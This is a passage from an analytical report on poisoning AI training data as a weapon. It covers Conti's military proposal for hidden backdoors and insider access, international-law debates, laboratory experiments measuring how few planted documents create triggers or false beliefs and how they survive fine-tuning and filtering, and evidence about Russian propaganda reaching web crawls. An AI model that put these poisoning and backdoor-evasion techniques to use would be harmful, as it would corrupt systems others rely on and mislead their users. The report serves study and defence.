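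Conti expects China and Russia to screen their data, so he prefers methods that are hard to notice. These include adding small distortions over a long period and planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. He thinks an engineer inside the adversary's programme would be most likely to succeed, but also the hardest and riskiest to arrange, and he suggests laboratories, universities and contractors as other routes of access. In support, he cites a finding that more than 90 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay after graduating. This is weak support, because people who stay in the United States would have difficulty altering files in a Chinese military laboratory.

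He acknowledges several risks. Adversaries can also poison the data used by the United States, which relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets. If a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner could blame Washington. Poisoning might also weaken trust in AI generally, a risk he accepts to protect American troops. He also says corrupted data may make misidentification statistically more likely, correcting the claim that it would "ensure misidentification".

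He expects benefits from both a hidden backdoor and the adversary's mistrust, but these are hard to combine. He hopes mistrust will make the adversary hesitate or go back to slower human decisions, but a suspicious adversary will also look for the backdoor.

Readers can easily mistake such an essay for a factual report. Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* repeats much of Conti's argument, including the remark about Chinese researchers, and says the US military "is now deploying" the tactic. It names no operation and no official who confirmed one.

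### Sabotage in peacetime

Conti mainly explains who in Washington would have to authorise the operation. Presidential approval does not make it lawful under international law. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, published in early 2024, Gary Corn, formerly the chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, and Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, had already examined whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data China uses to develop AI.

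Corn and Jensen think poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits. They also think China's AI research is extremely unlikely to count as an armed attack, so the United States could not justify sabotage as self-defence. The rule against intervention is a harder test. It forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Under this rule, they think the intended outcome matters more than whether the data is public or private, or even that someone corrupted it. If the United States meant to dictate China's actions or take away a protected right, the operation might be coercive. They find little state practice to settle the matter and say that they are "not advocating" such operations.

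Under their test, some versions of Conti's plan may be legally safer than others. Making a drone misread a vehicle looks like ordinary sabotage, but making a government abandon its AI targeting systems, which Conti also mentions as a benefit, comes closer to forcing a choice on that government.

Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, discusses both proposals in the Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026). He is fairly content with the law of armed conflict once fighting has begun. He worries that poisoning mostly happens earlier, when that law does not yet apply, and that harm during a later war does not bring the original act under it. Unlike Corn and Jensen, who see the lack of a clear prohibition as leaving a policy option open, White sees it as a defect in the law. He proposes to fill the gap with the Martens Clause, a provision in treaties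 on the laws of war that protects people under basic humanitarian principles in cases the treaties do not cover. A state would then have to ask whether it could foresee harm to civilians, how essential the affected systems were, and whether anyone could undo the damage. White concedes that the usual reading confines the clause to armed conflict and that it supplies no precise rules.

White also says that another Army lawyer, Major Emily Bobenrieth, found a legal gap here. Her own account of an expert panel, *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict for AI-Enabled Cyber* (Lieber Institute, 2025), comes close to concluding the opposite, that AI makes existing duties more complex without showing that the law is lacking. But the panel discussed operations during armed conflict, so its view does not address White's concern about peacetime.

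### When poisoning counts as an attack

During an armed conflict, an operation faces stricter legal limits if it is an "attack", which the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as an act of violence against the adversary. An attacker must aim only at military objectives, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take precautions to reduce that harm.

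Governments disagree about how this definition applies to computers. By the end of 2025, 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, and 32 of these covered the law of armed conflict (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026, *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*). Some governments count only operations that cause physical harm. Others also count operations that stop a system from functioning, and treat essential civilian data as a protected object. Even the broader view doesn't clearly cover poisoning, because a poisoned model still runs. Target-recognition software that can't recognise tanks has arguably lost its function, but that argument is much weaker for a chatbot that repeats one false story. Biggio and Kastelic also note that states may direct some cyber operations, including psychological ones, at civilians. Seeding the web with propaganda to change opinions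 would therefore usually fall outside the rules on attack.

Kwik offers the most detailed method for classifying these countermeasures. He assumes the AI controls or guides weapons, and sorts each countermeasure by what its creator wants the AI to do and what harm the creator can foresee.

| What the poisoner wants the system to do | Is it an attack, according to Kwik? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its owner's forces | Yes |
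| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its fire on other things, whatever they are | Yes, if the poisoner can reasonably foresee harm |
| Overlook the poisoner's forces | No, unless a serious loss of military capacity counts as violence |
| Make more errors of any kind | Yes, if the poisoner can reasonably foresee harm |

Poisoning is less likely than most countermeasures to meet this test, because months may pass before anyone uses the system. If someone makes a weapon more likely to fire, but its owner won't decide where to use it until next month, Kwik thinks the harm is too remote for the poisoner to calculate. A backdoor is the most likely to qualify, because whoever holds the trigger largely chooses when and where the error occurs. A false web page that misleads an officer through a chatbot's summary is even further removed from violence, because the officer still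 has to decide what to do. It would normally be a ruse, which the law permits.

Lawyers also disagree about who is responsible when a deceived force hits civilians. During the Second World War, false British intelligence reports led the Germans to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The *Oslo Manual*, a set of rules experts compiled in 2020, assigns responsibility to anyone who takes control of an enemy weapon, to the extent of that control. Kwik goes further and would treat the deceiver as the attacker whenever indiscriminate harm was foreseeable, because even a careful owner may not be able to detect the tampering.

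Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, doubts that corrupting an enemy's decision amounts to controlling its weapon, and warns that treating it as control could relieve the enemy of its own duty to take precautions. Kwik's scheme partly addresses this objection because it requires the owner to keep monitoring the system, regardless of who counts as the attacker. Bobenrieth's panel also thought that commanders must watch for signs of data poisoning in their own systems.

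Perfidy is a form of deception that is unlawful even in war. It means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting their trust in a legal protection and then betraying it, for example by feigning surrender. In 2024, Kwik thought the rule probably required a human victim, because a machine only executes its programming. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), he, White and Dora Velenczei argue instead that whether an act is perfidy should depend on how the deceived system behaves. If an armed convoy transmits medical codes, an enemy system holds its fire as the law requires, and the convoy then attacks, they would call that perfidy even though no person believed the codes. Otherwise, they point out, the forces whose machines most reliably respect medical convoys would be the easiest to exploit. The argument seems sound for systems that decide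 whether to fire, but it would seldom apply to a planted news story, which usually claims no legal protection for anyone.

### Spillover from the open web

Conti wants to corrupt selected targets, such as a model that identifies military vehicles, and leave civilian systems alone. This may be possible with a closed military model, because its developers can train it on their own photographs, intercepts and reports. Someone with access to that collection could alter it without affecting anyone else. Getting access is the hard part, which is why he emphasizes insiders so heavily.

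Kwik notes that an adversary can sometimes leave tampered data online and wait for a careless developer to collect it. Any other developer can collect it too. White's case against treating poisoning as ordinary sabotage centres on datasets that militaries and civilians share and reuse. Corrupting these can unintentionally affect humanitarian systems or public infrastructure, whereas spoiling an armoured vehicle's fuel has limited consequences for civilians.

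If American forces planted the false story about a fuel shortage for an enemy's chatbot, public chatbots could also repeat it to an allied staff officer, a relief agency planning its convoys, or Americans at home, although the Army says Americans are not targets for influence. American intelligence analysts might see the story on the web and then in a model's summary, and take the summary for confirmation. Hershkovitz warns of this shared error, since analysts and AI systems increasingly draw on the same public sources. The Quicksilver planners could tell their own commanders that Patton's army was imaginary, but nobody could warn every ally and citizen who uses a chatbot without also warning the enemy.

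The publisher could narrow the effect by writing in the enemy's language, but models learn from many languages together and may carry a claim from one to another. Conti suggests limiting it with triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. But if the poison were on the open web, any model trained on it could acquire the backdoor, and anyone who discovered the trigger could use it. Taking the pages down would not remove copies already in web archives.

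The law restrains this kind of spillover only weakly. If seeding is not an attack, the publisher has no duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. It still has a general duty of care towards civilians, but only in wartime. White thinks human rights law might restrain a state that could foresee damage to civilian systems, but that law has limited reach abroad. Self-interest may restrain governments more than the law does. A country whose forces, companies and citizens rely heavily on public models has much to lose from polluting the web, and Conti himself describes the United States as particularly vulnerable.

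## Controlled experiments on poisoning training data

Researchers at universities, AI companies and a British government institute have measured how much planted text it takes to poison a language model, which the officers and lawyers who propose poisoning an adversary's AI do not measure. The researchers add planted text to a training set, train a model on it, and compare it with a model trained without that text. Most plant either a backdoor, which needs a trigger, or a belief, meaning a tendency to give the same false or slanted answer to anyone who asks. The models are much smaller than commercial ones because training a large model from scratch many times costs too much.

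### The first experiments

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examined ten popular datasets and described two ways an outsider could guarantee that chosen material would end up in them. Some publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of fixed files, so whoever buys an expired address controls what later users download from it. Others take snapshots of a site such as Wikipedia at predictable times, so an edit made just before the snapshot stays in the dataset even if a moderator soon reverses it. The team knew of no real attack of this kind at the time.

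Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested how text planted in training data affects a model. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each (words or parts of words), with planted text making up 0.1 per cent of the data. They tested four behaviours separately. Three needed a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the private text in the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a belief, did not. The team then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and a second stage that trained them towards preferred answers.

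Three of the four behaviours measurably survived this later training, but compliance with harmful requests did not. The trigger for that behaviour still disturbed the output, often making it incoherent, but the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. Gibberish output survived even when only 0.001 per cent of the training data was poisoned. The team did not test belief manipulation at such low levels, so that figure does not show how much propaganda an attacker would need.

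Every model in this experiment was trained on the same amount of text, so the results couldn't show whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents.

### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the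 data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until a rare trigger phrase appeared in its input, then produced random words and symbols. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a number that rises as text becomes less predictable, and the team counted the attack as successful if it rose by more than 50.

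The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, where it raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The gibberish also began after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text the model had processed in between.

The team found the same pattern with two other behaviours. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

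These results are strong within their scope because the team varied the amount of clean text directly and repeated each run, but they cover only simple behaviours in fairly small models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether the behaviour would last if the pretrained models were turned into chatbots.

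Making a chatbot produce gibberish is also of little use to a propagandist. It would be useful to someone who wanted the chatbot to break down whenever it retrieved certain web pages, which is closer to what the US Army calls attacking a system than to influencing an audience.

### Fixed counts and fixed shares

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was about 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, which came to 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035 per cent. The table lists these shares alongside the number of documents of the same length that an attacker would need to fill 0.1 per cent of the data, the share Zhang and colleagues used. The last row is a hypothetical larger corpus.

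| Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | about 6 million |

If an attack needs poisoned documents to make up a fixed share of the training data, the attacker must plant more of them as the data grows, so a developer gains some protection by collecting more text. If it needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the attacker's work stays the same as the data grows, and the attacker gains more places to plant them. One person could write 250 documents, but six million would require automation, and a defender would be much more likely to notice them.

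An attacker has to write the documents and also get them into the training set. Anthropic thinks the second step has always been the main difficulty, and points out that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a comment left on someone else's website is to enter training data. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They then replaced real comments with planted text in offline copies of the pages. About 72 per cent of the planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived an openly published set of quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of about 0.13 per cent per page. At that rate, an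 attacker who wanted 250 comments in the training data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section. The team also found that automated advertisements would not work, because the crawler does not capture their text.

Graf and colleagues consider 190,000 attempts feasible with automation. However, their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments are unlikely to have the same effect as 250 documents.

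General damage to a model does seem to depend on the poisoned share of its training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates this share, ε, to the increase in the model's perplexity on clean text, Δ, by the formula Δ(ε) ≈ Cεᵃ, where C and a are constants estimated from the experiments. Under this formula, if the developer doubled the training data, an attacker would have to plant twice as much text to do the same damage.

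### Rare triggers and contested subjects

A fixed number of poisoned documents probably suffices for a rare trigger phrase because no other training data shows the model what follows that phrase. Adding another trillion tokens of unrelated text does not contradict the attacker's documents.

By contrast, the training data may contain a great many passages that give different answers to a contested question, such as who started a war. The model's answer depends partly on the balance among them. The attacker's 250 documents would be a tiny minority of the relevant text, and more text about the war would dilute them further. The 250-document result therefore can't be applied directly to propaganda.

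*Layer of Truth* (2025), by Svetlana Churina and colleagues, suggests that repeatedly training a model on the same plausible falsehood may reinforce it, much as people come to believe claims they hear often. A determined publisher might supply half of everything written about one obscure official or village, though no outsider could supply half of a web crawl. The fuel-shortage story in the earlier example would therefore probably be easier to plant than a new account of a famous battle.

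Repeating a false claim in training data has diminishing returns. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model accepted the facts 8 per cent of the time after one document per fact, 28 per cent after 100, and 32 per cent after 500.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean text can strengthen a backdoor. They fine-tuned models on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an American bird name that went out of use after the 1830s. When Michael later asked about other things, at most 10 per cent of the models' replies sounded like someone from the nineteenth century. They then added 20,000 requests from users called James and Alice, answered with bird names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 72 per cent in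 one model and 77 per cent in another, but stayed low for other users.

Their explanation is that the 600 examples alone do not establish whether the old-fashioned style is tied to bird questions or to Michael. The clean examples rule out bird questions as the cue, which leaves Michael. In a related experiment with a different trait, the effect disappeared when the team removed the trigger from the poisoned examples. The work used fine-tuning, with far fewer examples than pre-training involves, but it is another reason not to assume that more clean data always weakens an attack.

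### Planted beliefs

Zhang and colleagues planted beliefs in the form of comparisons, 50 between products and 50 between facts. They tested whether a model gave a planted statement, such as that HP printers are better than Epson's, a higher probability than its opposite. The poisoned models consistently favoured the planted statements. After all its later training, one model's reply to a user stated that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both.

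Planted text can therefore override a well-known fact, but this experiment used a lot of it. The planted text made up 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens, or at least a million for each comparison. A million tokens is more than twice what the 250-document study used for an entire backdoor.

Graf and colleagues tested smaller amounts of poisoned data on models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using three pairs of rivals such as Boeing and Airbus. Before any chatbot training, their largest model favoured the chosen brand in 52.5 per cent of tests when trained on clean data, which is close to chance. This rose to 63.7 per cent with 0.001 per cent of the training data poisoned, and to 71.5 per cent with 0.1 per cent poisoned. Preferences between similar brands are probably easier to shift than facts, since the rest of the data doesn't clearly favour either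 side.

Medical misinformation is closer to wartime propaganda, because the false claims can hurt people who act on them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001 per cent of a model's training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8 per cent without a trigger, a modest effect from a very small share of the data, and scores on standard language tests did not change. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also found that models kept similar scores on standard tests after researchers fine-tuned them on bad advice about vaccines, drugs and medical tests. The second attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, but the results suggest that a hospital or ministry could not rely on general tests to detect either kind of tampering.

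Deception planners judge success by what the target decides, but most of these experiments measure only the model's answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, also tested a decision based on those answers. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. In direct tests, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8 per cent of the time. They then had a simple program pick the capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. The program chose the false capital between 2.7 and 21.3 per cent of the time, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

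The gap is partly due to the game, which can correct for one wrong answer. Even so, a model that fails every direct question about a fact may still support mostly correct decisions. The false-capital figures also understate the damage. With one model, the program's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points, but it chose the false capital only 10 points more often. Many of the remaining errors were cities that nobody had planted.

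Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires and charged 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately, but the posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. When asked for a public briefing, the models included the claim in 7 of 9 answers.

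Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of them. In a follow-up, the models still learned the false story from passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described the charges as arrests for arson. The experiment covered one claim, and the posts made up 1.76 per cent of a short training run, a much larger share than they would make up of the web. Still, it shows how a planted story could enter a staff briefing without the detail that a fact-checker would recognise.

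### Survival through later training

A planted effect matters mainly if it survives the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Experiments have had mixed results, and survival seems to depend on what the attacker plants.

Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened planted preferences. In their largest model, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data raised the preference for the chosen brand by 19 percentage points before fine-tuning but by only 2.6 points afterwards. In their smallest model, 7.4 of 18.6 points remained. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that planted beliefs survived two stages of later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The teams used different comparisons and fine-tuning data, and neither set of results explains the other. If preferences fade more in larger models, lightly seeding the web with slanted comparisons would have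 little effect on a commercial chatbot, but Graf and colleagues tested models only up to 1.3 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about models the size of commercial chatbots.

Backdoors may become more durable as models grow. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent poisoned, and then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made them run a program of the attacker's choosing. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 13 per cent of test requests for the smallest model (600 million parameters) and 93 per cent for the largest (4 billion). With a rare trigger, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5 per cent.

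Cutting the poisoned share to 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens, made the attack much weaker but did not eliminate it. That is slightly more text than was needed to produce gibberish reliably in the 250-document study. Harmful actions that must survive later training probably require more planted text than gibberish does, at least in models of this size.

The kind of insider Conti hopes to recruit, one with access to fine-tuning data, might find larger models easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) compared models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour faster from poisoned fine-tuning data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model needed 15 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 23.

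Further training on clean text does not reliably remove what an attacker has planted. Souly and colleagues found that such training slowly weakened their backdoor, which made models switch to German, but the speed varied with how they had planted it. When Tian and Rizoiu gave poisoned models more training that left out the affected countries, the false capitals rose from 121 to 146 of 165 answers.

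Training on the true capitals corrected the direct answers almost completely, but it did not always correct the models' decisions. When false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training, the card-picking program was right only 10.8 per cent of the time after the correction, which is worse than chance. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, it was right 82.7 per cent of the time, compared with 88.4 per cent for clean models given the same correction. The web is more like this second case, because a propagandist can add false pages but can rarely delete true ones.

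### Filtering and detection

Developers can also try to remove planted text before training. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested discarded most pages with planted comments, but they discarded pages with ordinary comments at nearly the same rate. Such filters screen for poor writing, repetition and the wrong language, none of which appear in a well-written lie. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In the team's tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted beliefs. Gibberish attacks, which needed the fewest documents in the laboratory, are therefore one of the easiest kinds to remove, while plausible false claims need more text but are more likely to survive.

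*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that inspect or alter fine-tuning data and found that poisoning could survive even when the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and what it was meant to promote. The poisoned examples in Clarke and colleagues' experiments did little alone and became effective only after someone combined them with clean ones, which makes them harder to catch by checking datasets one at a time.

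Checking the finished model has similar limits. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary tasks and, without the trigger, ran the attacker's program in at most 0.06 per cent of trials. A planted belief is easier to find because it needs no trigger, but the tester has to ask about the right subject and know the right answer. Alber and colleagues checked a model's medical output against a structured database of biomedical knowledge. This caught 92 per cent of the harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful. An intelligence staff has no comparable database for an ongoing war.

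## Searches for state propaganda in training data

Researchers know what they have planted in laboratory experiments, but to find out whether real propaganda has reached commercial models, they have to search public web archives or check whether a model can recite particular texts. Most public concern is about a group of websites called the Pravda network, but so far there is better evidence about state media that governments publish openly for people to read.

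### The Pravda network

Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. Its *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes at least 193 sites on the same infrastructure. The oldest group, which dates to 2013, consists of 147 sites for places in Russia and Ukraine, many of them carrying fairly harmless local news. Another 41, registered between April and December 2022, are for Russian speakers in and around Ukraine. In June 2023 the operators launched five more for Western countries, with "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their addresses.

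The sites publish no original reporting. Software copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official bodies, then translates them, sometimes badly. One French article called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months, and in November 2023 they averaged about 31,000 visits each.

Viginum traced the network to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The EU sanctioned the company and its founder in 2025, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reported a significant expansion only weeks after the French report. By early 2025 the network had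 97 sites, including ones about NATO, North Korea and President Macron.

The most quoted figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is a rough estimate. It comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation. The group counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours in early 2025 and scaled up the average. One Serbian-language site published more than half of the articles counted. The site about the United States, which was not in the sample, published more in 48 hours than all ten together, so the true total may be much higher.

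NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by a company that rates news sites, soon presented the estimate as a count of 3.6 million articles in 2024, a year the sample did not cover. Pulse-Z cites Institute for Strategic Dialogue figures of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or 2.2 million for the year, and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025.

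Few people seem to read the network's sites. The American Sunlight Project found that the site about the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer.

### Evidence of intent

The American Sunlight Project inferred from this mismatch between output and readership that the most likely intended audience was search engines' crawlers and the programs that collect training data. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material to make language models more likely to repeat a particular narrative.

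Its researchers noted that the sites had no search box, pictures overlapped and the home pages often did not scroll properly. Russian propagandists have spent heavily elsewhere when they wanted a human audience, so the poor design suggested that these sites were not meant for human readers. The researchers also noted that the Western branch dated from February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT.

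The timing is weak evidence, because the operators were already using the same method. The 2022 sites have nearly the same design and editorial line as the Western ones, and the first of them appeared seven months before ChatGPT. The operators could simply have been extending an existing business into new languages. Cheap automation would also explain the bad layout, whoever the audience is.

Search engines explain much of the rest. VIGINUM found that the French site did not rank near the top for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but came first on Google for an odd string of words about a Palestinian union leader. Someone who wanted clicks from people following the news would aim for this. VIGINUM's report does not mention AI as an audience.

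The operators may have other motives. The American Sunlight Project also suggested that they might want to saturate the web so that other sites cite the network, or to make claims more believable by having people see them in several places. Viginum had already found a Wikipedia editor adding two of the French site's articles as sources on a page about the Red Sea. DFRLab emphasises that the network lets sanctioned Russian outlets reach foreign readers who can no longer visit them directly.

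The operators may also want to impress whoever pays them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a sceptical study of chatbot answers, notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor whose client judged its work by the number of articles would have good reason to build sites like these, though it is only a guess that Tigerweb works on such terms.

The most direct evidence of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. On 27 January 2025, he told a round table there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard describes his audience as Russian officials, so the idea had evidently reached people who could act on it.

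But Dougan was speaking a year and a half after the Western sites launched. NewsGuard shows that the network republishes his stories, but doesn't show that he runs it or advises Tigerweb. And some of his remarks were about a different project, training AI models from a Russian perspective to correct what he saw as a Western bias.

This evidence doesn't justify the confidence of later accounts. The American Sunlight Project wrote that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. The following month, NewsGuard said it had "confirmed" a deliberate strategy, largely because chatbots repeated the network's claims. But chatbots could repeat those claims without anyone having planned it. The operators probably began by targeting search engines and human readers, and may have come to value chatbots later. A developer cleaning training data can ignore whether the operators intended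 to influence chatbots, but a military analyst can't, because military deception is by definition deliberate.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, examined whether the Pravda network's articles had reached Common Crawl. In November 2024 the whole archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000.

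DFRLab attributes the increase partly to how the operators set up the site. Its robots.txt file points to a sitemap, a list of pages that makes the whole site easy to copy. Ordinary publishers do the same to attract search engines, so the sitemap does not show what the operators intended. Common Crawl's software also seems to have given the site higher priority starting in late 2024.

Each crawl contains roughly two billion pages. Even if all 40,000 Pravda pages had been in one crawl, they would have made up only 0.002 per cent of it. They accumulated over many crawls, so their share of any one crawl is smaller. DFRLab nevertheless expects them to "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It cites the 250-document study, but the documents in that study trained models to produce gibberish rather than opinions about a war.

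The prediction is more plausible for obscure subjects than for the invasion of Ukraine, on which there are far more than 40,000 pages of other English text. The count excludes the network's sites in other languages, in which there may be less competing text. A developer's filters could still remove the pages before training.

### The text-completion test

DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned propaganda from the archive. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta that anyone can download. A base model has not yet been trained to act as a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and compared its continuation with the original.

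| Material | Copies in Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 in November 2025 | Too recent to test |
| RT article on biological laboratories in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 in 2023 | Completed almost word for word |
| A news site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
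| Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese PR firms | Many pages, but those checked had no article text | Not reproduced |
| Press releases linked to Glassbridge | Archived with their text | One completed almost word for word |

The RT result is good evidence that Meta trained the model on that article's text, because a model is very unlikely to produce the rest of a particular news article by chance. It is weaker evidence about where the text came from, because other sites may have copied or quoted the article and DFRLab cannot tell which copy was in the training data.

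A model can recite an article without endorsing it. It can complete a dictator's famous speech, for example, and still describe the dictator accurately when asked. DFRLab's test of recitation was what the Joint Chiefs would call a measure of performance, not of effectiveness. DFRLab did not test what a chatbot built on this model would tell a user about laboratories in Ukraine.

A failed completion is much harder to interpret, because models can recite only a little of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports a similar test of a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages, using documents known to be in its training data. The developers gave the model the first half of each of 965 documents. Only 51 continuations overlapped substantially with the real second half, and most of those were computer code or parallel translations. One exception was a long Estonian medical text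 that the developers had included several times. Llama 3.1 405B is far larger and has probably memorized more, but its failed completions are hard to interpret for the same reason.

DFRLab therefore reads too much into the Doppelgänger result when it concludes that the campaign "has made little progress in compromising LLMs". Meta's filters may have removed the site's pages, or the model may have been trained on all of them and still be unable to recite any.

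The Glassbridge result has a clearer explanation. Most Glassbridge pages load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's software does not run JavaScript, so it saved these pages without their articles, an unintended effect of the sites' design.

The press releases did not have this problem. The model completed one that advertised a documentary about the Iraq war by CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. CGTN released the documentary while President Biden was attending a summit on democracy. DFRLab's picture of the press release comes from PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so the model may not have learned the text from a Glassbridge site.

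The test gives no result for the Pravda network because the model's training data ends in December 2023, and eleven months later the archive still held only 37 pages from the network's English-language site. DFRLab acknowledges this, but also announces that training data "has already been compromised". The evidence supports that claim only for one RT article and some press releases. Finding out whether any model has learned from Pravda pages would require testing a newer base model, ideally with a comparison set of ordinary news articles.

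### Openly published state media

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 8.26 million English-language pages from openly state-run Russian outlets in FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl made for training language models. That is about 200 times the 40,000 Pravda pages. The count covers twelve years and includes some duplicates, but all of these pages had passed the filters, which DFRLab could not establish for the Pravda pages.

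State media of all countries made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025. Outlets under government control supplied 39 per cent of state-media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025, while independent public broadcasters supplied the rest. The team applied 2025 labels to every year, including for the American agency that runs Voice of America, which changed category in 2025. With 2022 labels, the government-controlled share still rises, from 33 to 82 per cent.

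The last jump, from late 2024, happened mainly because independent publishers began blocking crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 34.2 per cent of 3,668 news outlets refused OpenAI's training crawler. A government that wants foreigners to read its news does not have the same reason to refuse.

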